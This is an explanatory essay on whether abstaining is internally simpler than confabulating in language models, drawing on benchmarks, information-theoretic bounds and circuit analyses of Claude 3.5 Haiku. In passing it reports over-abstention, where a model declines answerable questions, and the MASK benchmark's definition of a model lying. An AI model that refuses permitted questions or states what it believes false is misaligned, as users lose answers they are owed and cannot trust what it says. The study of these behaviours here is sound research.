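# Whether abstaining is internally simpler than confabulating in neural networks

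## Background: how a language model answers, abstains or makes something up

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It will usually give the right date when asked when the basketball player LeBron James was born. If asked the same about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, a model sometimes abstains, saying it has no information about him, and sometimes confabulates, supplying a date anyway. It is less clear which behavior is simpler inside the network, in any of several senses of "simpler", and whether "I don't know" is a default state or something that training has to build.

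Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, with the invented name. The model declined to answer without intervention, but made something up when the researchers strengthened an internal signal that normally accompanies names it recognises. The same network can therefore either abstain or make something up when it doesn't know the answer.

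How often a model answers correctly, hallucinates or abstains depends on more than how much it knows. The benchmark *KGHaluBench* (2026) sorts responses into these three categories. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, tied on knowledge, each matching the facts in 38.8% of responses. Yet Gemma hallucinated on 58.67% of questions and Llama on only 30%, because Llama abstained far more often (by subtraction, on about 31% of questions against 3%). Caution can also leave many questions unanswered, as with Claude Sonnet 4, which declined 49.4% of the benchmark.

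### What counts as abstaining

Abstention means declining to give an answer, and its wording can vary. Under the grading instructions for *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline when they should, abstentions include "I don't know", "I can't say" and responses that point out a problem with the question. A reply that takes the question as written and adds no caveat does not count.

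A model that withheld answers at random would have a lower hallucination rate without making any better decisions, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. Abstention is useful when it is selective, meaning that the model declines when it does not know the answer and answers when it does. A model can fail at this by answering a question it should decline (false commitment) or by declining one it should answer (false abstention).

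Models also decline for reasons other than ignorance. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built matched questions around different reasons for declining. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous until someone adds the year of the film. "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" is about a book that does not exist, and replacing the title with *Pride and Prejudice* makes the question answerable. Ferrando and colleagues call it a knowledge refusal when a model declines a question like this for lack of information. A model asked for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock may know how to do it, and declining because the request looks harmful is a safety refusal. The two kinds of refusal can sound much alike, and experiments are needed to show whether they share any internal mechanisms.

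### What counts as confabulating

A confabulation is a specific, plausible answer that a model gives without the knowledge to support it. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

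*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change it.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define confabulation more strictly than Farquhar and colleagues do. They rephrase the question, vary the instructions and change the sampling settings. An error is a confabulation if no variant yields either the right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and a semantic illusion if some variant yields the right answer. The second term comes from the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" though they know it was Noah. The two definitions classify one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples differently. Asked for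 the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues use this to illustrate confabulation, but under the stricter test the wrong answer would be a semantic illusion, because the model could also give the right one.

Much of the literature does not choose a definition of hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The hallucination rate in one paper may therefore include responses that would count as abstentions in another.

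Some false answers look like confabulations but arise differently. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, count a statement as a lie when it contradicts what the model believes and the model makes it to get someone to accept it as true. They establish the belief by asking the model about the same matter several times without pressure, and record that it has no belief if its replies disagree or show no knowledge. A confabulating model is in roughly that position, because it has no belief for its answer to contradict.

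A model can also repeat a false claim that it learned in training. *TruthfulQA* (2021) coined the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely given the training text, including popular misconceptions. A model tends to give the same answer each time in these cases, and much of what it learned supports that answer, but the text it learned from was wrong.

### From the question to the first word

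A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities by dividing e^z, where z is the token's logit, by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. The software then picks a token, often with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Because of this randomness, a model asked for the same person's birthday three times can give three different dates.

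The choice between answering and abstaining can show as early as the first word. After the question about Wilson Brown, "Unfortunately" can lead to an abstention and "He" to a made-up date. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the highest-scoring token that begins an abstention with the highest-scoring other token, before the model had written anything. The comparison matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases on average.

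Between the question and the logits lie the layers. Qwen3-4B, the small open model at the centre of the work by Itai and colleagues, has 36 of them. At every token position the network carries a list of numbers, 2,560 in this model, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron). Leaving out some rescaling, the arithmetic is

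stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output.

Attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP sublayer works on one position at a time and seems to do much of the factual recall. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the experiment that supported this view. Researchers added noise to the words "Space Needle" in a prompt so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then put the original activations back, one layer and position at a time, to see which ones restored the answer. The results suggested that early MLP sublayers at the position of the name recalled the fact, and that later attention heads carried it to the end of the prompt.

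Because each component adds its output to the stream, researchers can also split a token's final score into the contributions of individual heads and sublayers. Some of these contributions will favour an answer and others "I don't know".

### How training enters

In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and is not specifically trained to answer questions. Pretraining does not favour abstaining either. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors but would fail as a model of the text.

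Fine-tuning turns the base model into a chat model, which responds as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the network to reproduce example responses. To teach abstention, they can test the model and use "I don't know" as the example response to the questions it gets wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. TruthRL, a method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examine, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. An answer with probability p of being right receives p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so guessing has a higher average reward than abstaining only when p is above one half. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) lists some models that become too conservative after training of this general kind and others that still hallucinate.

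### Finding a signal, and finding out whether the network uses it

Researchers look in the residual stream for features, which are directions in the activations that represent something recognisable, such as a familiar name. A single number in the stream rarely means anything on its own. Networks represent more concepts in the stream than it has dimensions, so one number may respond to several unrelated things.

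A sparse autoencoder proposes candidates. It is a separate network that researchers attach to a frozen model and train to expand an activation vector x into a much longer list, with most entries at zero, and then to rebuild x from the few that remain:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here each d is the direction of one feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding x and the amount of feature activity. There are typically 16 to 128 times as many features as numbers in x, so a stream of 2,560 numbers has between about 41,000 and 328,000 features. The features rebuild x imperfectly, and people label them afterwards by looking at what makes each one active. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, therefore treats these features as candidates that still need causal validation.

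A linear probe is easier to apply. Researchers collect activations from questions that the model can answer and questions that it cannot, then fit a weighted sum that tells the two apart. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain information about whether the model can answer. The network may not use that information, however; in the words of the survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, "Decodability is not causality". The probe may even have learned the task itself, rather than detecting a distinction the network already makes.

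The usual measure of how well such a score separates two groups is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose a probe for "cannot answer" gives three unanswerable questions the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three answerable ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The unanswerable question scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Farquhar and colleagues predicted wrong answers from how much the meaning of a model's replies varied between samples, and reached an average AUROC of 0.79.

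AUROC measures only how well a score ranks the questions. A model that abstained only when this made-up score passed 0.95 would answer all six questions, and the AUROC would still be 0.89. A network can therefore contain a good signal that it lacks the answer and still confabulate.

Testing whether the network uses a signal requires changing the signal and observing the output. Ablation removes a component or a direction, for example by setting it to zero. Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to an activation x while the model runs, giving x + αd, where α sets the strength and a negative α subtracts the direction. To find a direction for missing knowledge, Itai and colleagues took 64 pairs of questions like the one about the two novels, averaged the activations over the unanswerable questions, and subtracted the average over their answerable twins. Because the twins share a template,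 the difference should reflect little besides the missing knowledge. Adding the direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions had no such effect.

A weakness of interventions is that they can push a network well outside its normal range. Itai and colleagues excluded the early layers because steering there often broke the generated text, and Ferrando and colleagues steered with vectors about twice as large as the residual stream. Steering can show that a direction is able to drive the behaviour, but ablation is a closer test of whether the behaviour ordinarily depends on that direction.

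### Two accounts of "I don't know"

According to the default account, a model abstains unless evidence that it knows the answer switches abstention off. It confabulates when something in the question is mistaken for such evidence. This account draws chiefly on *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

On the learned account, a trained network guesses unless further training teaches it to abstain and ties abstaining to signs of ignorance. It can therefore confabulate wherever that learned abstention is missing or too weak, even if nothing misfires.

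## What "simpler" can mean inside a network

The default account and the learned account differ on what a network does when it has no evidence either way. If a default ought to be the simpler behaviour, the answer depends on what "simpler" means. The word has at least four meanings here, and they do not rank abstaining and confabulating in the same order.

Rule length is how long a description of the behaviour has to be, given what the network already computes. "Always reply 'I don't know'" is a very short rule, and so is "name a date". "Abstain when the name is unfamiliar" is nearly as short if some quantity in the network already tracks familiarity.

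Computation is the work a network does on each question. This measure is hard to apply to transformers because a network such as Qwen3-4B runs all 36 layers for every token, whether the token begins a date or an abstention. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the choice between the two usually shows before the first word, so it tends to fit into a single pass. A difference in computation would therefore have to be in how many layers or components the behaviour depends on, or in how many extra passes it takes. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a method that uses extra passes on four commercial models. The model answers the question twice, independently, then judges in a third call whether the answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The method reduced wrong answers in every model, but it also reduced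 right answers.

Information is the number of bits the network must store to choose correctly at a stated error rate. The rule "abstain when the name is unfamiliar" may be one line long, but it works only if the weights store something about every familiar name. A task that requires more information doesn't always require more computation. A large lookup table stores a lot of information, but looking up an entry takes almost no computation. Breaking a cipher may require an infeasible amount of computation and no stored facts.

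The last meaning of "simpler" is closer to the network that training starts with. A base model already continues a question in some way, and training can easily reach behaviours close to that continuation, even if they would be complicated to build from nothing.

| Behaviour | Rule | Computation | Information | Distance from a base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstaining | One fixed reply | Next to none | None | Large in output, possibly small in weights |
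| Always guessing | "Give an answer of the right type" | Little | Which type of answer fits, and which answers are common | Small |
| Selective abstention | Short, given a signal of ignorance | A test on top of the answer | The stored answers, plus something about which questions they cover | A new link from ignorance to abstaining |
| Correct recall | For arbitrary facts, as long as the list of facts | One lookup, or more if the answer needs working out | Every answer | Large for facts missing from the training text |

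### Abstaining at the right time

The argument that abstention is simpler starts from the true premise that "I don't know" needs no stored fact. The same reply works for Wilson Brown and every other nonexistent player. No reply is simpler than a fixed one, whether simplicity is measured by rule length, computation or information.

A fixed reply is not selective, though. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that abstains selectively. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates and its rule is short, but it has to store the list of questions that determines when it abstains. A language model has no such list, so it needs another way to detect ignorance, and in practice that detector will make mistakes.

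Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions, and its guesses on the other 400 are right 10% of the time. If it always answers, it gets 600 + 40 = 640 right and 360 wrong. Suppose it also has a detector for whether it knows an answer, and the detector is right 90% of the time on both groups. The model then answers 540 of the questions it knows and abstains on 60. It abstains on 360 of the questions it does not know and answers the other 40, getting 4 right by chance.

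| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 640 | 360 | 0 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Abstain on 420 questions at random | 371 | 209 | 420 |
| Abstain by the 90% detector | 544 | 36 | 420 |
| Abstain by a perfect detector | 600 | 0 | 400 |

With the 90% detector, the model abstains as often as it would at random, but gives 173 fewer wrong answers and 173 more right ones. Even a perfect detector lowers the number of right answers from 640 to 600, because the model no longer makes lucky guesses. Whether the reduction in errors justifies that loss depends on how heavily the scoring counts errors.

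### Whether detecting ignorance is easier than knowing

The next premise is that a detector takes some computation, but less than producing the answer would. Kalai and colleagues give an example on OpenAI's page about their paper. When asked a question in Māori, a small model that knows no Māori can simply reply "I don't know", whereas a model that knows some has to work out how confident it is.

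The Māori question is a thought experiment about a small model that knows no Māori, so the model only needs to recognise the language to know that it should abstain. Patchy knowledge is harder to deal with, as the source of the example notes, and most of what a language model knows about people, books and dates is patchy. The example therefore shows that a weak model can abstain easily, but not that abstaining stays easy as the model learns more. If anything, detecting gaps in knowledge should be hardest for a model that knows a moderate amount, since a model that knew everything would have no gaps to detect. The example also concerns only what a small model can do. The same model could make up an answer just as easily, and nothing in the example makes abstaining more likely.

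Kalai and colleagues add that being calibrated "requires much less computation than being accurate". A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Their paper discusses an extreme case of this gap, in which a model is asked to decrypt a message without the key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient procedure can find the answer, while "I don't know" is valid and takes no work. But picking a message at random takes hardly any work either. A model that does this passes the paper's weak test of calibration perfectly, even though it is wrong almost every time. The fact that calibration in this sense takes little computation is therefore no argument for abstaining over guessing.

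### The theorem on generating and judging

A theorem in the same paper links how well a model generates answers to how well it can judge them. The theorem divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts V and errors E, both nonempty. A base model p̂ gives each text a probability, and err is the total probability it puts on errors. The training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors.

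Next, turn the model into a judge. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The judge calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let err_iiv ("is it valid") be the share of test items that the judge gets wrong. Then, for any model and any error-free p,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

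The last term is δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts that the judge classifies as valid. It measures miscalibration at a single threshold by comparing how often the model produces texts in A with how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if δ is not zero, scaling all the probabilities in A slightly up or down would reduce the training loss, and a reasonably flexible model can learn to do that.

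For a model that responds to prompts, the inequality has the same form. The second term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt, and the threshold becomes 1 divided by that smallest number. This version assumes the prompts in training and in use come from the same distribution.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above it has a probability of more than 1/|E| under the model but only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so the model generates these errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test. Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Twice their share of the test equals p's total probability below the threshold, and the model's total there is within δ of that. At most |V| of the texts below the threshold are valid, and the model gives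 each a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total and errors account for the rest. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data, but the training text would always answer a question about it with the right date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives each one 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the test. No reply is above the threshold, so δ = 0. By the theorem, the error rate must be at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

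A model that always abstains makes no errors. Its judge is no more accurate, because the judge also rejects the right date, but δ rises to 1, since the model puts all its probability on a reply that the training text never gives here. The right-hand side of the bound then falls below zero, so the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero. Abstaining therefore avoids error by departing from the training text, a consequence Kalai and colleagues accept in their 2026 version, where they expect well-aligned models to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

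For calibrated models, then, generating valid answers is at least as hard as judging them. This gives only limited support to the idea that a detector could be simpler than the mechanism that produces the answer. The theorem compares error rates and holds for any probability distribution over texts, however it is computed. It doesn't measure layers or bits, or imply that a network contains a judge. The judge also rates candidate answers, whereas selective abstention requires rating questions. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, no judge can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, but it may be quite easy to detect that the person is unfamiliar. The name-recognition signal that Ferrando and colleagues strengthened in Gemma 2 may be such a detector.

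### A guess needs no stored fact either

The main objection to the argument that abstention is simpler is that a guess, like "I don't know", requires no stored fact. The comparison so far has been between abstaining and giving the right answer, but a model that lacks the right answer can only abstain or guess. To guess "15 June" when asked for a birthday, a network needs to know that the question calls for a date and roughly what dates look like, and pretraining has already taught it both.

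Computer scientists have studied a close parallel in data structures. *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008) considers a table that records whether each name in a collection is a girl's or a boy's. If the table may return anything for a name outside the collection, it needs barely more than one bit per name and does not have to store the names themselves.

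The construction uses hash functions, which convert each name into a few positions in an array of bits. A lookup combines the bits at those positions with the exclusive-or operation, which returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The builder chooses the bits by solving a system of linear equations so that every name in the collection gives the right result. A name from outside the collection also leads to a few positions, whose bits also combine to 0 or 1. The table therefore works as designed when it returns "girl" or "boy" for such a name, and it does so just as quickly as for a name in the collection.

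Making such a table abstain takes extra space. The Bloomier filter, a design that Dietzfelbinger and Pagh describe, adds log₂(1/ε) bits to each entry, where ε is the chance of accepting an unknown name as known. Say there are 1,000 facts, each with an 8-bit answer (one of 256 possibilities). Ignoring small overheads, a table that returns arbitrary answers for unknown names takes 8,000 bits. With 7 more bits per fact, it takes 15,000 bits and wrongly accepts one unknown name in 128. The 7 bits don't depend on the length of the answer, so if each answer took 100 bits, they would add only 7% to the total. Detecting unknown names can therefore take little space compared with storing the answers, as the argument for abstention supposes, but a table that detects them is still larger than one that only guesses.

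Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, extend this kind of accounting to language models. They treat the model as a tester that gives each plausible claim a confidence score, with the facts it has learned scattered at random among a vastly larger number of claims that are not facts. For a tester that rejects a share ε_K of the facts and accepts a share ε_N of the non-facts, the minimum memory per fact in bits is

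(1 − ε_K) log₂[(1 − ε_K)/ε_N] + ε_K log₂[ε_K/(1 − ε_N)].

If the items are questions that the model can or cannot answer, the same formula gives the memory needed for the detector in the 1,000-question example, at least for a model that might face far more questions than it can answer. With a 10% error rate on both answerable and unanswerable questions, the detector needs about 2.5 bits per known fact. With a 1% error rate on both, it needs about 6.5 bits, and the model would give about 4 wrong answers instead of 36. As the number of possible claims grows without limit, so does the memory needed to reject every non-fact, unless the tester also rejects all the facts.

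Guo and Li prove that a model with limited memory minimizes log loss, a common measure of error in training, by giving all facts the same high confidence, giving a fraction q of the non-facts exactly that confidence too, and giving the rest zero. One might instead expect it to express doubt, with middling confidence in everything it half remembers. With b bits per fact, q is 2^(−b), so two bits per fact leave a quarter of the non-facts with the same score as facts, and no threshold can separate the two.

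Trained networks come fairly close to this theoretical minimum. Guo and Li trained small two-layer transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. A model with one parameter per string gave some strings outside the set as much confidence as the learned ones, and its scores used about 12% more information than the minimum. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 items at a time, either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs (book identifiers). The twelve runs came within 14–22% of the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but did not measurably improve the trade-off between memory and error.

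These facts were designed to have no pattern, and the networks had to recognise strings rather than answer questions. In ordinary questions, an odd name or an obscure subject is a hint that the model doesn't know the answer. A network may well track such hints already because they help it predict text, and then much of what it needs to detect its ignorance is already in place. The Māori question is an extreme case, because the language itself is a hint that covers every question asked in it. I would not use 2.5 bits per fact as an estimate of what a chat model needs to detect ignorance.

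The accounting also leaves open which state is the default. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh describe an older structure, the Bloom filter, which only reports whether an item is in a set. It starts as an array of zeros, and storing an item sets a few bits to 1. A lookup accepts an item only if all of its bits are 1. An empty filter therefore rejects everything, while a filter with stored items accepts an unknown item if those items have set all of its bits. This resembles the default account, in which the network rejects unless something matches and confabulation is a false match. The table of girls' and boys' names fits the learned account, because it returns an answer to everything unless it is given extra bits. Either design can store facts efficiently, so only experiments on real networks can show which one a language model resembles.

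### Distance from the starting network

The case that guessing is simpler than abstaining is clearest when "simpler" means closer to a base model. Kalai and colleagues study arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where one answer gives no clue to another. The training text in their setting sometimes answers a question and sometimes replies "I don't know". They prove that a calibrated model's error rate on these facts is, apart from some small terms, at least the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

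They also construct a learner that comes close to this minimum. It memorises the answers it has seen. For each question, it abstains at exactly the rate found in the training text, and when it has no stored answer, it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the possible ones. Whether the learner knows the answer has no effect on how often it abstains. In this idealised setting, a model learns the phrase "I don't know" and how often to use it from examples in the training text, but it doesn't learn to use the phrase specifically when it lacks the answer.

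Suppose a base model abstains 1% of the time on some type of question. Making it always abstain multiplies the probability of that reply by 100, which is a distance of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per question, from the base model. Making it never abstain multiplies the probabilities of the other replies by only 1/0.99, a distance of about 0.014 bits.

A change's size in the weights can be quite different from its size in the output. If the abstention begins with a single token, raising that token's logit by about 9.2 on every question would take its probability from 1% to 99%. This constant increase might require a small change to the weights, but the model would then abstain on everything. To abstain selectively, the model has to vary the increase with some signal of its ignorance, and how much training must change the weights depends on whether the base model already has such a signal.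 The starting point also matters, because a chat model that already abstains on most unfamiliar names would have to change more to guess than to keep abstaining.

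## The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in what sense they are a default

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial chat model that Anthropic released in October 2024, abstains on at least some unfamiliar names. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to say in one word which sport Michael Batkin, a fictitious person, plays. It apologized in two sentences, saying it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. But when the researchers gave the same model only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it named a sport.

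"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" provides the main evidence for the default account in its explanation of Claude 3.5 Haiku's apology. It proposes that the question's format already pushes the network towards declining, and that features for familiar people and topics cancel that push.

### Attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues traced what produces the apology using attribution graphs, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Each graph covers one prompt and one output token, and shows which features raised or lowered which others as the model produced that token.

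The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to predict what the MLP sublayers add to the residual stream, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point in the network. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about a hundred are typically active at a given token.

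The researchers put these features in place of the MLP sublayers, copy the attention patterns from the original run, and add error terms to make up the remaining difference. With those parts fixed, the input to a feature t is a plain sum over everything that feeds into it:

input to t = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here each a is the activity of a source, such as an earlier feature, and each w is how strongly that source pushes t up (if positive) or down (if negative). The feature becomes active when the sum passes a threshold. A full graph can have millions of these connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential ones, label the features by hand, and group similar ones.

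The graph describes the substitute network, so it gives only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers change the same features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are a selection.

A graph normally shows only active features, so it can omit an abstention feature that was switched off, even if that is why the model answered. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the researchers got around this by comparing a prompt with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looking at features active in at least one of them.

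### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

For the Batkin question, Lindsey and colleagues traced the first token of the reply, the "I" of "I apologize". One path in the graph runs from features for sport to features that push towards naming a sport. A competing path runs through a group of "can't answer" features. These are active in text where the Assistant, the character that a chat model plays, questions the premise of a request or says that it lacks the information. (Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety refusals also begin with "I apologize", but there the push comes from features for harmful requests.)

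The "can't answer" features receive input from two groups of features. One group responds broadly to the Human/Assistant format, the labels that mark whose turn it is in a conversation. The other group, the "unknown name" features, responds to the tokens of Batkin's name and to a general feature for first names. The label "unknown name" is partly an inference from these features' place in the circuit, since they are active on last names quite generally.

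On this question, the push to abstain was much stronger than the push to answer. The model gave "I" a probability of 99.7% and "Chess" 0.01%. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the logit for "I" was about 9.2 higher.

The researchers then asked the same question about Michael Jordan, and the model gave "Basketball" a probability of 99.9%. The "can't answer" features were at most 10% as active as they had been on the Batkin question. In the graph, features for Jordan inhibit the "can't answer" features and also provide the input to a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit them too. This group is active when someone asks the Assistant about people or things it is likely to know about, and it resembles the name-recognition features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2.

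Some made-up numbers show how the parts combine. Suppose the Assistant format adds 3 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, an unfamiliar name adds 2, and the known-answer group subtracts 4 when it is as active as it is for Jordan. Suppose also that the feature turns on when the sum exceeds 1. On the Jordan question the sum is 3 − 4 = −1, so the feature is off. On the Batkin question the known-answer group was actually at 28% of its Jordan level, which in this example subtracts about 1.1. The sum is 3 + 2 − 1.1 = 3.9, so the feature is on. The feature would also be on, with a sum of 3, for a question with no name and no sign of a known answer, which is why the circuit is a candidate for a default.

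Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by setting groups of features to large multiples of their usual activity. A negative multiple pushes in the opposite direction.

| Question | Group changed | First words afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I" (start of the apology) 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10× | "Chess" 39%, "Tennis" 11.5%, "Hockey" 7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at +5× | "Chess" 51%, "Tennis" 14%, "Hockey" 9%, "I" 9% |
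| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20× | "Chess" 88%, "Soccer" 2% |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball" 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" at +20× | "I" 54%, "Basketball" 34%, "None" 11% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" at −20× | 91% on an opening that led to words such as "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" and "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" at +20× | "Basketball" 99% |

All three changes to the Batkin question made the model guess. Raising the known-answer group to +5× moved "Chess" from 9.2 logits behind "I" to about 1.7 ahead, and reduced the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features to about a third of their former level or less. None of the changes gave the model any information about Batkin. Lindsey and colleagues found that the word "sport" in the question activates a general "say a sport" path, which also contributed to the correct answer about Jordan.

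The circuit therefore contains two pushes that don't depend on knowing anything about the person. A question about sport favours naming a sport, and the Assistant format favours declining. When the name is unfamiliar, the push to decline is much stronger, but the push to guess remains, and the model names a sport when the researchers suppress the push to decline. Both paths are short in the simplified diagrams, so the diagrams give no reason to call abstaining simpler than guessing. Nguyen and colleagues measured how such a balance builds up from layer to layer in other models.

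The changes to the Jordan question had less clear results. Raising the "can't answer" features made an apology the most likely reply, as expected from the graph, though "Basketball" kept about a third of the probability. Suppressing the known-answer group should also have led to an apology. It stopped the model from saying "Basketball", but the words that replaced it are not how Claude 3.5 Haiku usually abstains, and "Playoffs" is not an abstention. Raising the "unknown name" features had almost no effect.

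### Josh Batson and Andrej Karpathy

The other pair of examples concerns real people. When asked to name one paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model apologised and said that it could not confidently name one. The graph resembled the one for Batkin. The "can't answer" features received input from the Assistant features and from two features that seem to represent unknown names. None of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were active.

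Lindsey and colleagues then switched those known-answer features on at two strengths. At +5×, the model first called Batson a researcher who had written several papers, but then said it could not confidently cite a title. At +15×, it called him an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", an invented work on ethical decision-making in business. The weaker setting had already mostly switched off the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, but the model still didn't name a paper. Suppressing those features stopped it from opening with an apology, but evidently something else, or the same features becoming active again later in the sentence, can still produce an abstention. An attribution graph for the first token wouldn't show this.

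Andrej Karpathy is a much better-known AI researcher. When asked for one of his papers, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper by other people. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model failed to abstain because it recognised the name, even though it didn't know the answer. Once it had begun to answer, that paper was a sensible guess.

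Pushing the known-answer features down to −10× made the model decline, but without admitting ignorance. It said that it could not name a paper without knowing which field the user had in mind, and added that Karpathy had written numerous influential papers. Weak activity in the known-answer features can't fully explain the original error, because these features were also weakly active for Batkin, about whom the model declined to answer. The outcome depends on how strong the inhibition is relative to how strongly the model treats the name as unfamiliar.

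The Karpathy example may not be a clean case of a confabulation that begins with a wrongly triggered override, though it is often taken as the model case. In a longer version of the reply, printed in one of the paper's figures, the model first credits Karpathy as a co-author of the ImageNet paper, then says that its main authors wrote it before his time at Stanford, and finally names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which he did co-write. The network therefore had a correct answer stored, and its known-answer features were right in that sense. Its mistake was to name the wrong paper first. Kim, Gal and colleagues exclude errors on questions that the model can answer correctly under another variant of the prompt, so this might not count as a confabulation under their strict definition. Abstaining would have avoided the error, but it would have been a false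 abstention because the model could name one of his papers.

The Batson experiment is better evidence that switching on the known-answer features can make the model invent an answer, since nothing suggests that the model knew any of his papers. But researchers triggered the override artificially, so the experiment doesn't show how often it goes wrong on its own. Measuring that would require examining many spontaneous errors and checking whether the model had the answer in each case.

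### How much the interventions establish

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the interventions had to be strong compared with how active the features ordinarily are. The settings in the table run from five to twenty times normal activity. Setting a group of features to −10× also differs from setting it to zero, because a negative value adds a strong push in the opposite direction. Setting the "unknown name" features to zero on the Batkin question would therefore test whether the Assistant format alone is enough for an abstention, but setting them to −20× can't. The same concern arose later in Gemma 2. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) found that raising an unknown-entity feature to a high but natural value increased abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a value beyond its natural range.

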